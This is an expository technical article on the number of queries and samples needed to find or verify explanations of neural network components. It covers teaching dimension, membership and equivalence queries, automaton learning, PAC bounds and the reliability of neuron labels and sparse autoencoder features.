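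*Recursive teaching*, which Zilles and colleagues introduced in 2011, builds the ranking from the class itself. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a procedure that runs in rounds until no explanations are left. Each round removes the explanations with the smallest teaching sets, then recomputes the remaining explanations' teaching sets, which may now be smaller. Explanations removed in later rounds rank higher. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest teaching set used in any round. No other ranking of a finite class has a lower worst case, because the lowest-ranked explanation in whatever remains must always be told apart from all the rest.

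In the exception class, the first round removes the 16 explanations with an exception, each of which needs one input. That leaves only the base explanation, which needs no inputs because it has no rivals left. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, while the teaching dimension is 16. In terms of ranking, the auditor starts by assuming the base explanation and drops it only when shown an exception.

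If the auditor ranks the base explanation last, singling it out takes all 16 inputs again. It takes only three if he ranks three particular exceptions above it and the other thirteen below. A ranking can therefore serve as a list of the exceptions worth checking, which seems to be its most defensible use here.

The ranking that saves the most inputs need not favour simple explanations. Among explanations of the form "on when all r of these properties are present", an auditor who prefers the shortest explanation needs r inputs instead of r + 1 (when r is less than n). For "French and contains a number", these could be 0111 and 1011, both off, which show that both properties are necessary. An auditor who prefers the *longest* explanation needs only one input, which saves up to n − 1. The detector is on for 1100, and "French and contains a number" is the longest of the four explanations that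 fit. Goldman and Kearns discuss an earlier measure by Natarajan that also favours the most specific explanation that fits.

The main objection to counting queries this way is that the saving comes from the assumed ranking, not from evidence. In the exception class, the auditor accepts the base explanation before making any queries, when all 17 members are still in the version space. If the detector has an exception at 1011, he is wrong, and the ranking does not make that less likely. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that recursive teaching carefully tailors its ordering to the class. The tailoring keeps teaching sets small but does not account for which explanations are more often true.

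An empty record is informative when a knowledgeable teacher produces it. She would have shown any exception she knew of, so the pupil can infer that there is none. A researcher probing a network can show only the exceptions she has found, so an empty record from her means at most that she looked and found none. How strongly this suggests that no exceptions exist depends on how thoroughly she searched, and therefore on the number of queries.

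A ranking of explanations can have evidence of its own. If a researcher had tested a hundred similar detectors on every input and found no exceptions, she could reasonably rank the exception-free explanation first for the next one. The support would then come from the earlier detectors and her judgement that this one resembles them, rather than from the explanation being short. When a researcher relies on a ranking to save queries, the auditor needs to see the ranking and the reasons for it along with the answers.

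### Bounds on recursive teaching dimension

Recursive teaching dimension also interests learning theorists because, unlike ordinary teaching dimension, it seems to follow VC dimension. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues reported the first results connecting the two in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (2014). A class is closed under intersection if, for any two of its explanations, it also contains the one that predicts "on" exactly when both do. The recursive teaching dimension of such a class is at most its VC dimension. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) describes a family of classes whose recursive teaching dimension is either equal to the VC dimension or 1 less.

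Bressan, Chepoi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs*, give a result similar to the exception example. They study certain ways of dividing the points of a graph into two parts. If the class of divisions has VC dimension d, its recursive teaching dimension is at most 2d + 2. They prove the same bound for the ordinary teaching dimension, but only after excluding the two trivial divisions that put every point on the same side.

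Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether some constant κ satisfies RTD(E) ≤ κd for every finite class E of VC dimension d. The question is still open. Hu, Wu and their co-authors proved the best known general upper bound, 39.3752d² − 3.6330d, in 2017. Earlier bounds were exponential in d. A computer-aided search has found classes whose recursive teaching dimension is 5/3 of their VC dimension, so κ must be at least 5/3. For d = 2, the quadratic bound is about 150, and a separate argument lowers it to 6. The largest known recursive teaching dimension for a class with d = 2 is 3.

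Most attempts to close the gap build a teaching set greedily. At each step they add the k inputs, with their values, that leave the fewest explanations consistent. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows that this fails when k is small. For k = 1, the paper describes a class of rectangles, with VC dimension at most 4, on which the greedy teaching set grows with the logarithm of the number of explanations, even though some members of the class have small teaching sets. For larger k, the greedy set grows more slowly but still without bound, until k reaches some fixed fraction of d. A proof of the linear bound would therefore have to consider many inputs together or exploit the class in some other way.

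In the related problem of sample compression, a scheme keeps a few entries of a record and rebuilds all the other recorded values from them. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps on the order of d² log² d entries. The previous general bound was exponential. An AI system found the proof, which fixes an arbitrary ordering of the explanations. The proof does not improve the bound on recursive teaching dimension, which Cai and colleagues still give as quadratic.

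Researchers have also asked how far preferences can go before they become the kind of private code that the original definition excluded. In *non-clashing teaching*, each explanation has its own set of inputs, and for any two explanations, at least one must fail to match the examples in the two sets combined. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) states that this model needs the fewest inputs of any that presents its examples as a single batch and meets the standard condition against collusion. It is also unknown whether its dimension can exceed the VC dimension.

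Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that every class of VC dimension 1 has a member with a one-input teaching set, so the recursive teaching dimension of such a class is at most 1. The result covers the exception class, but an auditor who has no ranking still needs all 16 inputs to single out its base explanation.

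## Finding an unknown explanation by choosing inputs

A teaching set lets a researcher prove an explanation she already has. To find the correct explanation, she has to choose inputs before she knows what it is and read the component's value on each. Learning theorists call each reading a *membership query*. In some explanation classes, finding the explanation takes only a few more queries than proving it, and in others it takes a million more.

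### Two lower bounds

The teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of queries needed in the worst case, as Goldman and Kearns point out, because any queries that single out an explanation form a teaching set for it.

The other bound comes from counting answers. If every answer is on or off, m queries can produce at most 2^m different records, even when each query depends on the answers before it. Two explanations that produce the same record both stay in the version space, so each explanation in the class E needs its own record. That requires 2^m ≥ |E|, or m ≥ log₂|E|. A randomised method that has to be right only three times in four still needs at least log₂|E| − 1 queries, as Bshouty (2017) notes in the survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*. If the component returns one of k values, with k > 2, the bound falls to log_k|E|.

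### Three searches

Suppose a detector turns on exactly when a text reaches a certain length, and the texts run from 1 to 1,023 words. There are 1,024 possible cut-offs, counting "never on". Two inputs are enough to prove a cut-off of 300 words, since the detector is off at 299 words and on at 300. To find an unknown cut-off, a researcher first tests a 512-word text. Either result leaves 512 candidates, so she next tests the middle of that range, and so on. After ten queries, which is log₂ 1,024, one candidate remains.

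Now suppose the detector requires exactly two of 1,000 yes/no properties. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 candidates, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 18.9, so the search takes at least 19 queries in the worst case. Repeated halving takes at most 20. The researcher numbers the properties and queries texts that have the first m properties and no others. Such a text turns the detector on only if both required properties are among the first m. She can find the smallest m that works in at most ten queries, and property m is one of the two. She keeps it in every later text and finds the other in the same way, with at most ten more queries.

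Suppose a component is on for exactly one of 2^20 inputs. A single query of that input proves it is the one, but finding it can take 1,048,575 queries, because each "off" result rules out only one candidate.

| Explanation class | Candidates | Inputs to prove | Logarithmic bound | Queries to find (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at some length up to 1,023 words | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
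| Two required properties out of 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 | 19 | 19 or 20 |
| On for one input out of 2^20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

The last two classes have the same teaching dimension and differ in size by a factor of about two, so the two lower bounds together can't explain why one search takes 20 queries and the other takes a million.

### Fixed lists and ready-made inputs

The first two searches are short because each query depends on earlier answers. A researcher who must choose all her queries in advance needs at least one query that distinguishes each pair of candidates. For the cut-off detector, she must include all 1,023 lengths, because cut-offs of 300 and 301 words give different predictions only for a 300-word input.

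For two required properties, a list of texts planned in advance can be much shorter. If she builds 60 texts at random, including each property with probability 2/3, the hardest candidates to tell apart are those that share a property, and one random text separates them with probability 8/27. About 500 million pairs of candidates share a property, so the expected number of pairs that all 60 texts fail to separate is about 0.35. At least 65 percent of such lists therefore separate every pair. For the component that is on for one input, a fixed list is as good as any other method, because each "off" rules out only one candidate.

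Finding required properties is a version of group testing, which Robert Dorfman introduced in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen soldiers for syphilis. If a pooled blood sample tests negative, nobody in the pool has the disease. Similarly, if the detector stays on after a researcher removes a group of properties from a text, none of them is required. When d of n properties are required and d is small compared with n, Bshouty reports that adaptive methods need on the order of d log n queries, while the best known lists of queries fixed in advance need on the order of d² log n. Two rounds of queries, with the second planned after the first, also need only on the order of d log n, which suits researchers who run a network on large batches of inputs. A simple adaptive method that repeatedly splits the groups containing a required property takes about 2d log₂ n queries and works even when d is unknown.

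All this assumes that the researcher can make whatever input she wants. Often she has only a collection of existing texts, and Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, show that this restriction can greatly increase the number of queries she needs. Suppose a detector's value depends on two measured quantities, so that each input is a point in a plane, and the detector is on for points on one side of a straight line. If the n available inputs lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. A researcher who can query only those n points may therefore face the one-input problem again and need n − 1 queries. If she can query any point in the plane, the number grows only with log n.

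Made-up inputs may be unnatural or hard to interpret, which is the traditional objection to them. This matters less when a network supplies the answers than when a person does, because the network returns a value for any input it accepts. The researcher must still be able to construct the input, and a text with exactly 437 chosen properties may not exist.

### Extended teaching dimension

The one-input class is hard to search because of a function outside it, "never on". If every query returns "off", the answers match that function, and the researcher has to query all but one of the inputs to narrow the class to one candidate.

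Hegedüs (1995), in *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, therefore extended the idea of a teaching set to functions outside the class. Let h be any function from inputs to on or off. A *specifying set* for h is a set of inputs such that at most one explanation in E agrees with h on all of them. The *extended teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest specifying set for whichever function needs the most inputs:

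ETD(E) = max over all h of min { |T| : T is a specifying set for h }

If h is in E, its specifying sets are its teaching sets, so the extended teaching dimension is never smaller than the ordinary one. The extended dimension is 1,048,575 for the one-input class, because specifying "never on" takes that many inputs. For the cut-off class it is 2. Any function that isn't a cut-off is on at some length and off at a greater one, and those two inputs rule out every cut-off. For two required properties it is 3, because specifying "on when at least 502 of the 1,000 properties are present" takes three inputs.

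The extended teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of membership queries. If the answers follow the worst h, at least two explanations still fit after any smaller number of queries. There is also an upper bound, which comes from the following halving argument:

1. Let the explanations in the version space vote on every input, and let h be the function that follows the majority.
2. Query every input in a smallest specifying set for h, which takes at most ETD(E) queries.
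3. If every answer agrees with h, at most one explanation remains and the search is over.
4. If some answer disagrees with h, at least half the version space voted the wrong way on that input. Discard those explanations and start again.

The version space can halve at most log₂|E| times, so the search takes at most ETD(E) × ⌈log₂|E|⌉ queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, by Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, replaces log₂ with the natural logarithm, which makes the bound about 30 percent smaller.

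Bshouty gives a sharper upper bound, which he credits to Moshkov:

(ETD(E) / log₂ ETD(E)) × log₂|E| + ETD(E)

The improvement comes from querying a single input whenever one splits the version space fairly evenly, instead of always querying a whole specifying set. Otherwise, a large majority of the version space agrees on every input, so an answer that contradicts the majority removes far more than half of the version space. For the one-input class, the sharper bound is about 2.1 million, twice the true number, while the simple bound is about 21 million. Moshkov also found classes that need as many queries as the sharper bound, up to a constant factor, so no general bound in terms of these two quantities can be much better.

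Wang and Dughmi describe a class in which a search can be efficient without eliminating a large share of the candidates early on. The candidates fall into n groups of 2^n. One input for each group shows whether the component belongs to that group, and n further inputs then reveal its position within the group, one binary digit at a time. With n = 16 there are 2^20 candidates, as many as in the one-input class, but 32 queries are always enough to find the right one. Eliminating the first half of the candidates can take about eight of those queries. Whether an efficient search can start this slowly in infinite classes is an open question.

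### Equivalence queries

In an *equivalence query*, the researcher proposes a complete explanation and receives either "correct" or a counterexample, meaning an input on which the proposal fails. The query's usefulness depends on what she can propose. *Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) illustrates this with the one-input class. If she can propose only members of the class, proposing "on only for x" may reveal only that the component is off at x. That removes one candidate, so the search may again take a million steps. If she can propose "never on", which she already knows is false, the only possible counterexample is the input she is looking for.

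In 1996, Hellerstein and colleagues showed how the number of queries needed to learn with both kinds of query depends on the size of certificates. A *certificate* that a function lies outside the class is a set of inputs such that no explanation in the class agrees with the function on every input in the set. For each function that the researcher may not propose, take the size of its smallest certificate, and let c be the largest of these sizes. The number of queries needed is at least c − 1 and at most about c log₂|E|. Chase and Freitag improve the upper bound to (c − 1)d + 1 when c is at least 2, where d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of wrong predictions that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing inputs one at a time. For the one-input class, d is 1. If proposals must come from the class, c is 2^20, so the new bound is also 2^20 instead of twenty times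 that.

Certificates can also show that an explanation class is wrong. Earlier, five queries singled out "French and contains a number" among the 81 conjunctions, although the detector came on whenever at least two of the four properties were present. The inputs 1100, 0011 and 0000 would have exposed the mistake. The detector is on for both 1100 and 0011, which share no property values, so the only conjunction that fits both is "always on". But the detector is off for 0000, so no conjunction fits all three. A researcher who uses queries only to choose among the explanations in her class may never run these three inputs.

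### Learning a finite automaton

The best-known algorithm that uses both kinds of query is Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for finite automata. A *finite automaton* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Each state is either on or off, and the automaton's value is that of the state it finishes in.

Consider a detector that is on when the text so far ends inside a quotation. Write q for a quotation mark and w for any other word. Two states are enough, "outside" and "inside", with q switching between them and w changing nothing. A researcher who knows only that the detector is some finite automaton proceeds as follows:

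1. She queries the empty text, q and w. The answers are off, on and off. Since q and the empty text give different values, they must lead to different states.
2. She needs to know where each symbol leads from the second state, so she queries qq and qw. The answers are off and on.
3. She provisionally treats texts with the same value as leading to the same state. So w and qq lead back to the first state, and qw stays in the second.
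4. She now has a destination for every state and symbol, and proposes the two-state automaton as an equivalence query. The reply is "correct".

The five membership queries alone did not justify that conclusion, because a detector that is on only when the text contains *exactly one* quotation mark gives the same five answers. For that detector, the reply would be a counterexample such as qqq, where the proposal predicts on but the detector is off.

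The algorithm then adds the counterexample and its beginnings, q and qq, to the texts it uses to represent states. The empty text and qq have the same value, but adding a q to each gives different values, so they can't lead to the same state. From then on, the researcher compares texts both as they stand and with a q added. This separates three states: no quotation marks, one, and more than one. Her second proposal is correct, after a total of thirteen membership queries and two equivalence queries.

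Angluin's algorithm needs at most as many proposals as the smallest correct automaton has states. The number of membership queries it makes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. Chase and Freitag give an algorithm whose query count doesn't depend on the length of the counterexamples.

No such guarantee is possible without equivalence queries. If the 2^20 inputs are strings of 20 binary digits, then for each string there is an automaton with 22 states that accepts only that string. With equivalence queries, the researcher needs at most 22 proposals, and the first counterexample to the proposal "never on" gives her the string. The search still takes just as much work, because whoever supplies the counterexample has to find that string among about a million others.

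### Who could answer?

Nobody has an explanation of a trained component that is known to be correct. One query can confirm a counterexample or an alleged exception, but an explanation is correct only if it holds for every input.

If the explanation class is narrow enough, the researcher can answer equivalence queries herself. Bshouty describes replacing each one with membership queries on a set of inputs that would expose any wrong proposal. An algorithm that makes m membership queries and e equivalence queries then needs at most m + es membership queries, where s is the size of the largest such set. If two automata differ on any text, they differ on one no longer than their combined number of states minus two. So if the researcher is sure that the quotation detector has at most three states, she can check her two-state proposal on all 15 texts of up to three symbols, which include qqq. If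 it may have 20 states, she needs more than two million texts. She also needs a reason to assume that the component behaves like a small automaton.

Otherwise she has to accept a partial substitute. She can test her proposal on random inputs, which may show that it is approximately right, or ask critics to look for failures. Someone with the weights can sometimes use a solver to search for an input on which the proposal and the component differ. Critics are probably the most common substitute in research. They are good at finding counterexamples, but their failure to find one doesn't show that the proposal is correct.

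### Few queries and little computation

The bounds so far count queries but not the computation needed to choose them, which can be enormous. In the halving argument, the researcher has to check what every explanation in the version space predicts. Finding the best adaptive strategy for a class written out as a list is NP-hard. Bshouty reports that always querying the input that splits the version space most evenly takes at most ln|E| times as many queries as the best strategy. This greedy method still has to go through the list.

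For Boolean circuits, the gap between the number of proposals needed and the computation needed to choose them is extreme. Suppose a component with 100 binary inputs is some circuit of at most 1,000 two-input gates. There are fewer than 2^25,000 such circuits. If the researcher could propose the majority vote of all circuits consistent with the counterexamples so far, each new counterexample would remove at least half of them. 25,000 proposals would then be enough, but no computer could count the votes of so many circuits.

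Results from cryptography suggest that this difficulty extends beyond the halving method. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved in 1991 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn certain classes of functions well enough to predict values on fresh random inputs, even with membership queries. A moderate number of examples determines such a function closely enough, but there is no fast way to work it out from them.

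In their proof, the unknown function contains a secret key. Suppose the inputs are encrypted messages, and the component's value is one bit of the decrypted message. With a membership query, the researcher can then learn that bit for any encrypted message they choose. Some encryption schemes appear to remain secure even against attackers who can make such queries. A method that learned to predict the component's value on new encrypted messages would break these schemes.

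The result covers Boolean formulas and networks of threshold neurons with a fixed number of layers. It also covers components that are on only when every automaton in a list accepts the input, although a single automaton is easy to learn with both kinds of query. The result rules out an efficient method that works for *every* function in these classes. It may not apply to trained networks, because the hard cases contain encryption keys and nobody has shown that ordinary neurons or attention heads resemble those cases.

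Angluin and Kharitonov need to assume only that one of three problems is hard: inverting RSA encryption, factoring a certain kind of product of two primes, or recognising squares in arithmetic modulo a composite number. A fast factoring algorithm would solve all three. The assumptions concern ordinary computers, because such an algorithm already exists for quantum computers, though nobody has built one large enough to run it on real keys.

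In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers too. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracks such claims, reported on 28 November that no lab had published a factoring algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog post helped start the rumours, rejected the claim that a lab had a practical polynomial-time method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented by 30 November.

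The advances published that month don't refute the assumptions. AI-generated papers from Google Research proved how long the number field sieve, an existing factoring method, takes to run, where earlier analyses had relied on unproven premises. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes a security executive who points out that this doesn't make the method faster. Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A cheaper attack at one key length doesn't contradict the assumption, which concerns how quickly the required computation grows as keys get longer.

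Even if factoring were easy, general Boolean circuits would probably still be hard to learn. Cryptographers can use any *one-way function* (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert) to build small circuits that no efficient method can learn from queries. Many candidate one-way functions are unrelated to factoring. A proof that P equals NP would show that none of the candidates is one-way and that circuits are efficiently learnable from equivalence queries. America 2.0 also found rumours of such a proof, but no published one.

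## Random inputs and approximately correct explanations

The query counts so far are for finding or proving an explanation that is right on every input. Often an explanation that is wrong on one input in a hundred is good enough, and a researcher who accepts that can draw her inputs at random instead of choosing them. Learning theorists call the resulting guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, and trace it to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Its first tolerance, ε, is the largest fraction of inputs on which the explanation may be wrong. Its second, δ, is the largest acceptable chance that the sample leads to an explanation that is wrong on a larger fraction than ε. These fractions are measured under a probability distribution over inputs, such as random draws from a collection of web text, and the researcher must sample from that same distribution.

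### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose the explanation class E is finite and contains the correct explanation. The researcher draws m inputs independently, reads the component's value on each, and reports any explanation that fits them all.

1. Call an explanation bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It fits one random input with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The draws are independent, so a bad explanation fits all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
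3. There are at most |E| bad explanations, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |E| × e^(−εm).
4. That chance is at most δ whenever m ≥ (ln|E| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, state this bound for every finite class. The detector that requires two of 1,000 properties has 499,500 candidates. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.12 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,612 random texts. Repeated halving needed only 20 queries, but it required texts built to order, while random sampling works with existing texts.

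The ln|E| term is the price of picking the explanation after seeing the answers. If the researcher fixes her explanation first, step 3 has only one candidate to worry about, and ln(20) / 0.01 ≈ 300 fresh inputs are enough. An explanation that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs passes this test less than 5 percent of the time. The test needs no explanation class at all, so the proposal can come from a language model or a hunch. (If it fails and she revises it, she needs fresh inputs for the revision.)

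Analyzing the sample more cleverly cannot remove the factor 1/ε. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that any method that works for every distribution needs a number of random examples at least proportional to (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

### What the tolerance permits

Depending on the distribution, the same ε can require the exact explanation or allow every candidate. Suppose each of the 1,000 properties occurs independently in half of all texts. Any wrong pair of properties then gives the wrong answer on at least a quarter of texts, so an explanation that errs on at most 1 percent of texts must be exactly right, and 57 random texts are enough to find it 95 percent of the time. Now suppose each property occurs in only 5 percent of texts. Each candidate then describes a detector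 that is on for one text in 400, so no two candidates disagree on more than 0.5 percent of texts. All 499,500 candidates are therefore approximately correct, and the researcher can meet the guarantee by picking one at random.

Random samples also tend to miss rare exceptions. Suppose a component follows the researcher's explanation except on one input in a million. The chance that m random inputs all miss the exception is (1 − 10^(−6))^m, which falls to 5 percent when m is about ln(20) × 10^6, or 3 million. A sample of 1,612 has a 0.16 percent chance of including it. By the PAC standard the researcher has still succeeded, since her explanation is wrong on far less than 1 percent of inputs. But if the component processes a billion texts from this distribution, the exception will occur about a thousand times.

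Random sampling can show that exceptions are probably rarer than a given rate. Proving that there are none requires testing every input in the single-exception class.

### A statistical theory of neuron labels

Researchers who label neurons in image networks usually start with a list of concepts, such as "cat" or "signage", and choose the one that best matches the neuron's activity on a set of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this reverses the usual machine learning problem of finding a network that matches human labels. Bounds from learning theory therefore carry over directly, and the resulting theorem is about components.

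The theorem makes two assumptions: the list of concepts is finite, and the images are independent draws from one distribution. It does not assume that any concept matches the neuron perfectly. Let r be a margin such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured similarity to the neuron is within r of its true similarity. The winner may then be overrated by up to r and the truly best concept underrated by up to r, so the winner's true similarity is at most 2r below the best available. If similarity means the fraction of images on which neuron and concept agree, then for n images and a list C,

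r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With a list of 1,198 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01, so the chosen label is within about two percentage points of the best. Without the assumption of a perfect match, n grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Coming within one percentage point of the best of 499,500 candidates requires about 336,000 inputs under this formula, compared with 1,612 under the earlier one.

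Rare concepts make the margin much wider for some measures. AUROC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. For a concept present in one image in a thousand, the same 50,000 images give an AUROC margin of about 0.33, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Yan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, where agreement, the share of images on which the concept and neuron match, converged fastest for both common and rare concepts. But fast convergence is a poor reason to choose a measure. In their rare-concept simulation, the neuron is on for 5 percent of images, including 90 percent of those with the concept. The concept agrees with the neuron on 95.08 percent of images, barely more than the 95.00 percent for a concept that is never present.

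The guarantee also applies only to the candidate explanations on the list. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray network with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. If the list omits the markings, a larger sample only increases confidence that "lung opacity" is the best explanation on the list.

Yan and colleagues' second contribution is a way to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the particular images in the dataset. They use a *bootstrap*, drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, labelling the neuron on each, and counting how often each label is assigned. They then collect labels, most frequent first, until these account for a chosen share of the runs. They applied this procedure to two labelling methods: NetDissect, which compares a neuron's activity with image regions that people have labelled,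 and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text.

| Network | NetDissect: average share of runs won by the top label | NetDissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: average share of runs won by the top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
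| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, a researcher who ran NetDissect once and published the winner would be reporting a label that, on average, wins little more than a quarter of the time. Reporting the set of labels is more honest. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept, provided the concept is on the list and beats all others by a fixed margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they are not independent because they all resample one original dataset. Any bias in that dataset can affect all 100 runs, and a kind of image missing from it is missing from every resample. The frequencies are informative about sampling noise, but the coverage guarantee looks weaker than the theorem suggests.

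### How much information a query carries

In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) count queries by the information in their answers. They study a different kind of explanation, which identifies the parts of a single input that matter to a network's output. The researcher hides random parts of the input, records the output each time, and works out which parts made a difference. The results apply to component explanations only by analogy.

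If k of d parts matter, there are "d choose k" candidate explanations. When all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes H bits, where H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With T queries, each query must supply H/T bits on average, which is the *explanation rate*. The *capacity* is the most bits that one answer can supply on average, under the best way of choosing which parts to hide. If the rate exceeds capacity, the probability of reporting the wrong explanation is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it approaches 1 as T grows with the rate held fixed. Neither adaptive queries nor unlimited computation helps. If the rate is below capacity, an exhaustive search over candidates succeeds with probability approaching 1, at least when the output is the sum of the parts' contributions plus random noise.

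If a component answers on or off without noise, each answer carries at most one bit, so identifying one of the 499,500 candidates takes at least 19 queries, as before. The information account also covers unreliable answers. If noise reverses 11 percent of them, capacity falls to half a bit per answer and the minimum rises to about 38 queries.

Random inputs are very poor at finding exceptions. Suppose two equally likely explanations differ on one random input in a million. Testing the component on an input where they differ supplies one bit of information, and testing it on any other input supplies none. A random input therefore supplies a millionth of a bit on average, because of how inputs are sampled rather than any property of the component.

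Karakaya and Ercetin tested the threshold on simulated explanations with 12 parts, two of which mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. Exhaustive search went abruptly from failure to success near the number of queries at which they estimated that the answers supplied 6 bits. Two standard regression methods needed more queries, so practical methods can fail even when the answers contain enough information.

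In a second experiment, the target was the face in a photograph of an astronaut. With 800 queries, the method located the face when the image was divided into about 60 regions, but not when it treated some 10,000 pixels separately. With 300 queries, accuracy collapsed as the number of regions approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute these failures to a rate above capacity. That may be right, but linear regression tends to perform poorly anyway when it has as many unknowns as data points, so the collapse in accuracy alone doesn't show that every method would fail.

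The theory is less convincing for networks whose parts interact, because it treats whatever a linear explanation misses as noise. In a trained network, that remainder is usually a fixed function of the input, and a richer class of explanations could capture some of it.

### Declaring the queries

Both theories take the distribution of queries as given. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should state this distribution and treat explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with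 random weights.

In the proposed framework, an interpretability task consists of a distribution μ over queries, a class of explanations, and a measure D of how far a predicted answer is from the true one. The *risk* of an explanation is its average D over queries drawn from μ. If the queries are plain inputs and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate that ε limits. μ can also include experiments that set internal values. A task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk. If several tie for the lowest risk, the researcher should report all of them.

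A small example shows how the choice of μ matters. A network copies a yes/no input to two internal units, A and B, and its output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the units alike can choose between them because they are interchangeable. Adding queries that force A or B on identifies the circuit with both units, because only that circuit predicts all the results.

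The framework also requires a comparison with networks known to lack the mechanism. In the paper, simple classifiers trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing in every layer. But in no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This kind of test takes little compute and catches a common mistake, but passing it shows only that training made a difference, and rival explanations of the trained network may pass too.

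A researcher could still choose a μ that favors her explanation. The paper allows this as long as she discloses the choice. Identifiability also concerns only what unlimited sampling could distinguish. Two explanations that differ on one input in a million have different risks, so the task of choosing between them is identifiable, but it still takes about 3 million random inputs to see the difference.

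### When the inputs come from somewhere else

All these guarantees hold only for the distribution sampled. Suppose 1 percent of a web collection is source code, and an explanation is right on everything except code. It meets the standard of ε = 0.01, but on a code repository it is wrong every time. A guarantee carries over when the distribution in use is close to the one sampled. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as under the sampled distribution, an error rate of 1 percent becomes at most 10 percent. But that condition has to be checked, and the guarantee puts no limit on the error rate for inputs that the sampled distribution never produces.

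Explanations of real components change with the data. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) described neurons that seemed to encode a concept on one dataset but not on others, partly because common text collections each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. More recent work mostly concerns features found by *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had one language model explain each feature and another score the explanation. Under the most stable scoring method, lasting differences between features accounted for 15 percent of the variation in scores across four text collections for one model and 41 percent for another.

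Some of that may be genuine, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text. But when van der Ben and colleagues kept the collection fixed and only redrew the examples, the figures were 18 and 7 percent. Larger samples reduce the variation between draws from one collection, but not the difference between collections.

An explanation can also fail on inputs written to match it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public catalogue had labelled as web development instructions. Texts generated from that label did not activate the feature, and its actual trigger was material on the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were selected to demonstrate a new method, so they don't indicate how common the problem is. They do show that a broad label and a narrow one can both look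 right on the texts where a feature is active, but differ in accuracy on texts from another source.

The failure can come from the search method rather than the component. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The language model Gemma 2 had features that worked across several datasets, but the standard search failed to find them.

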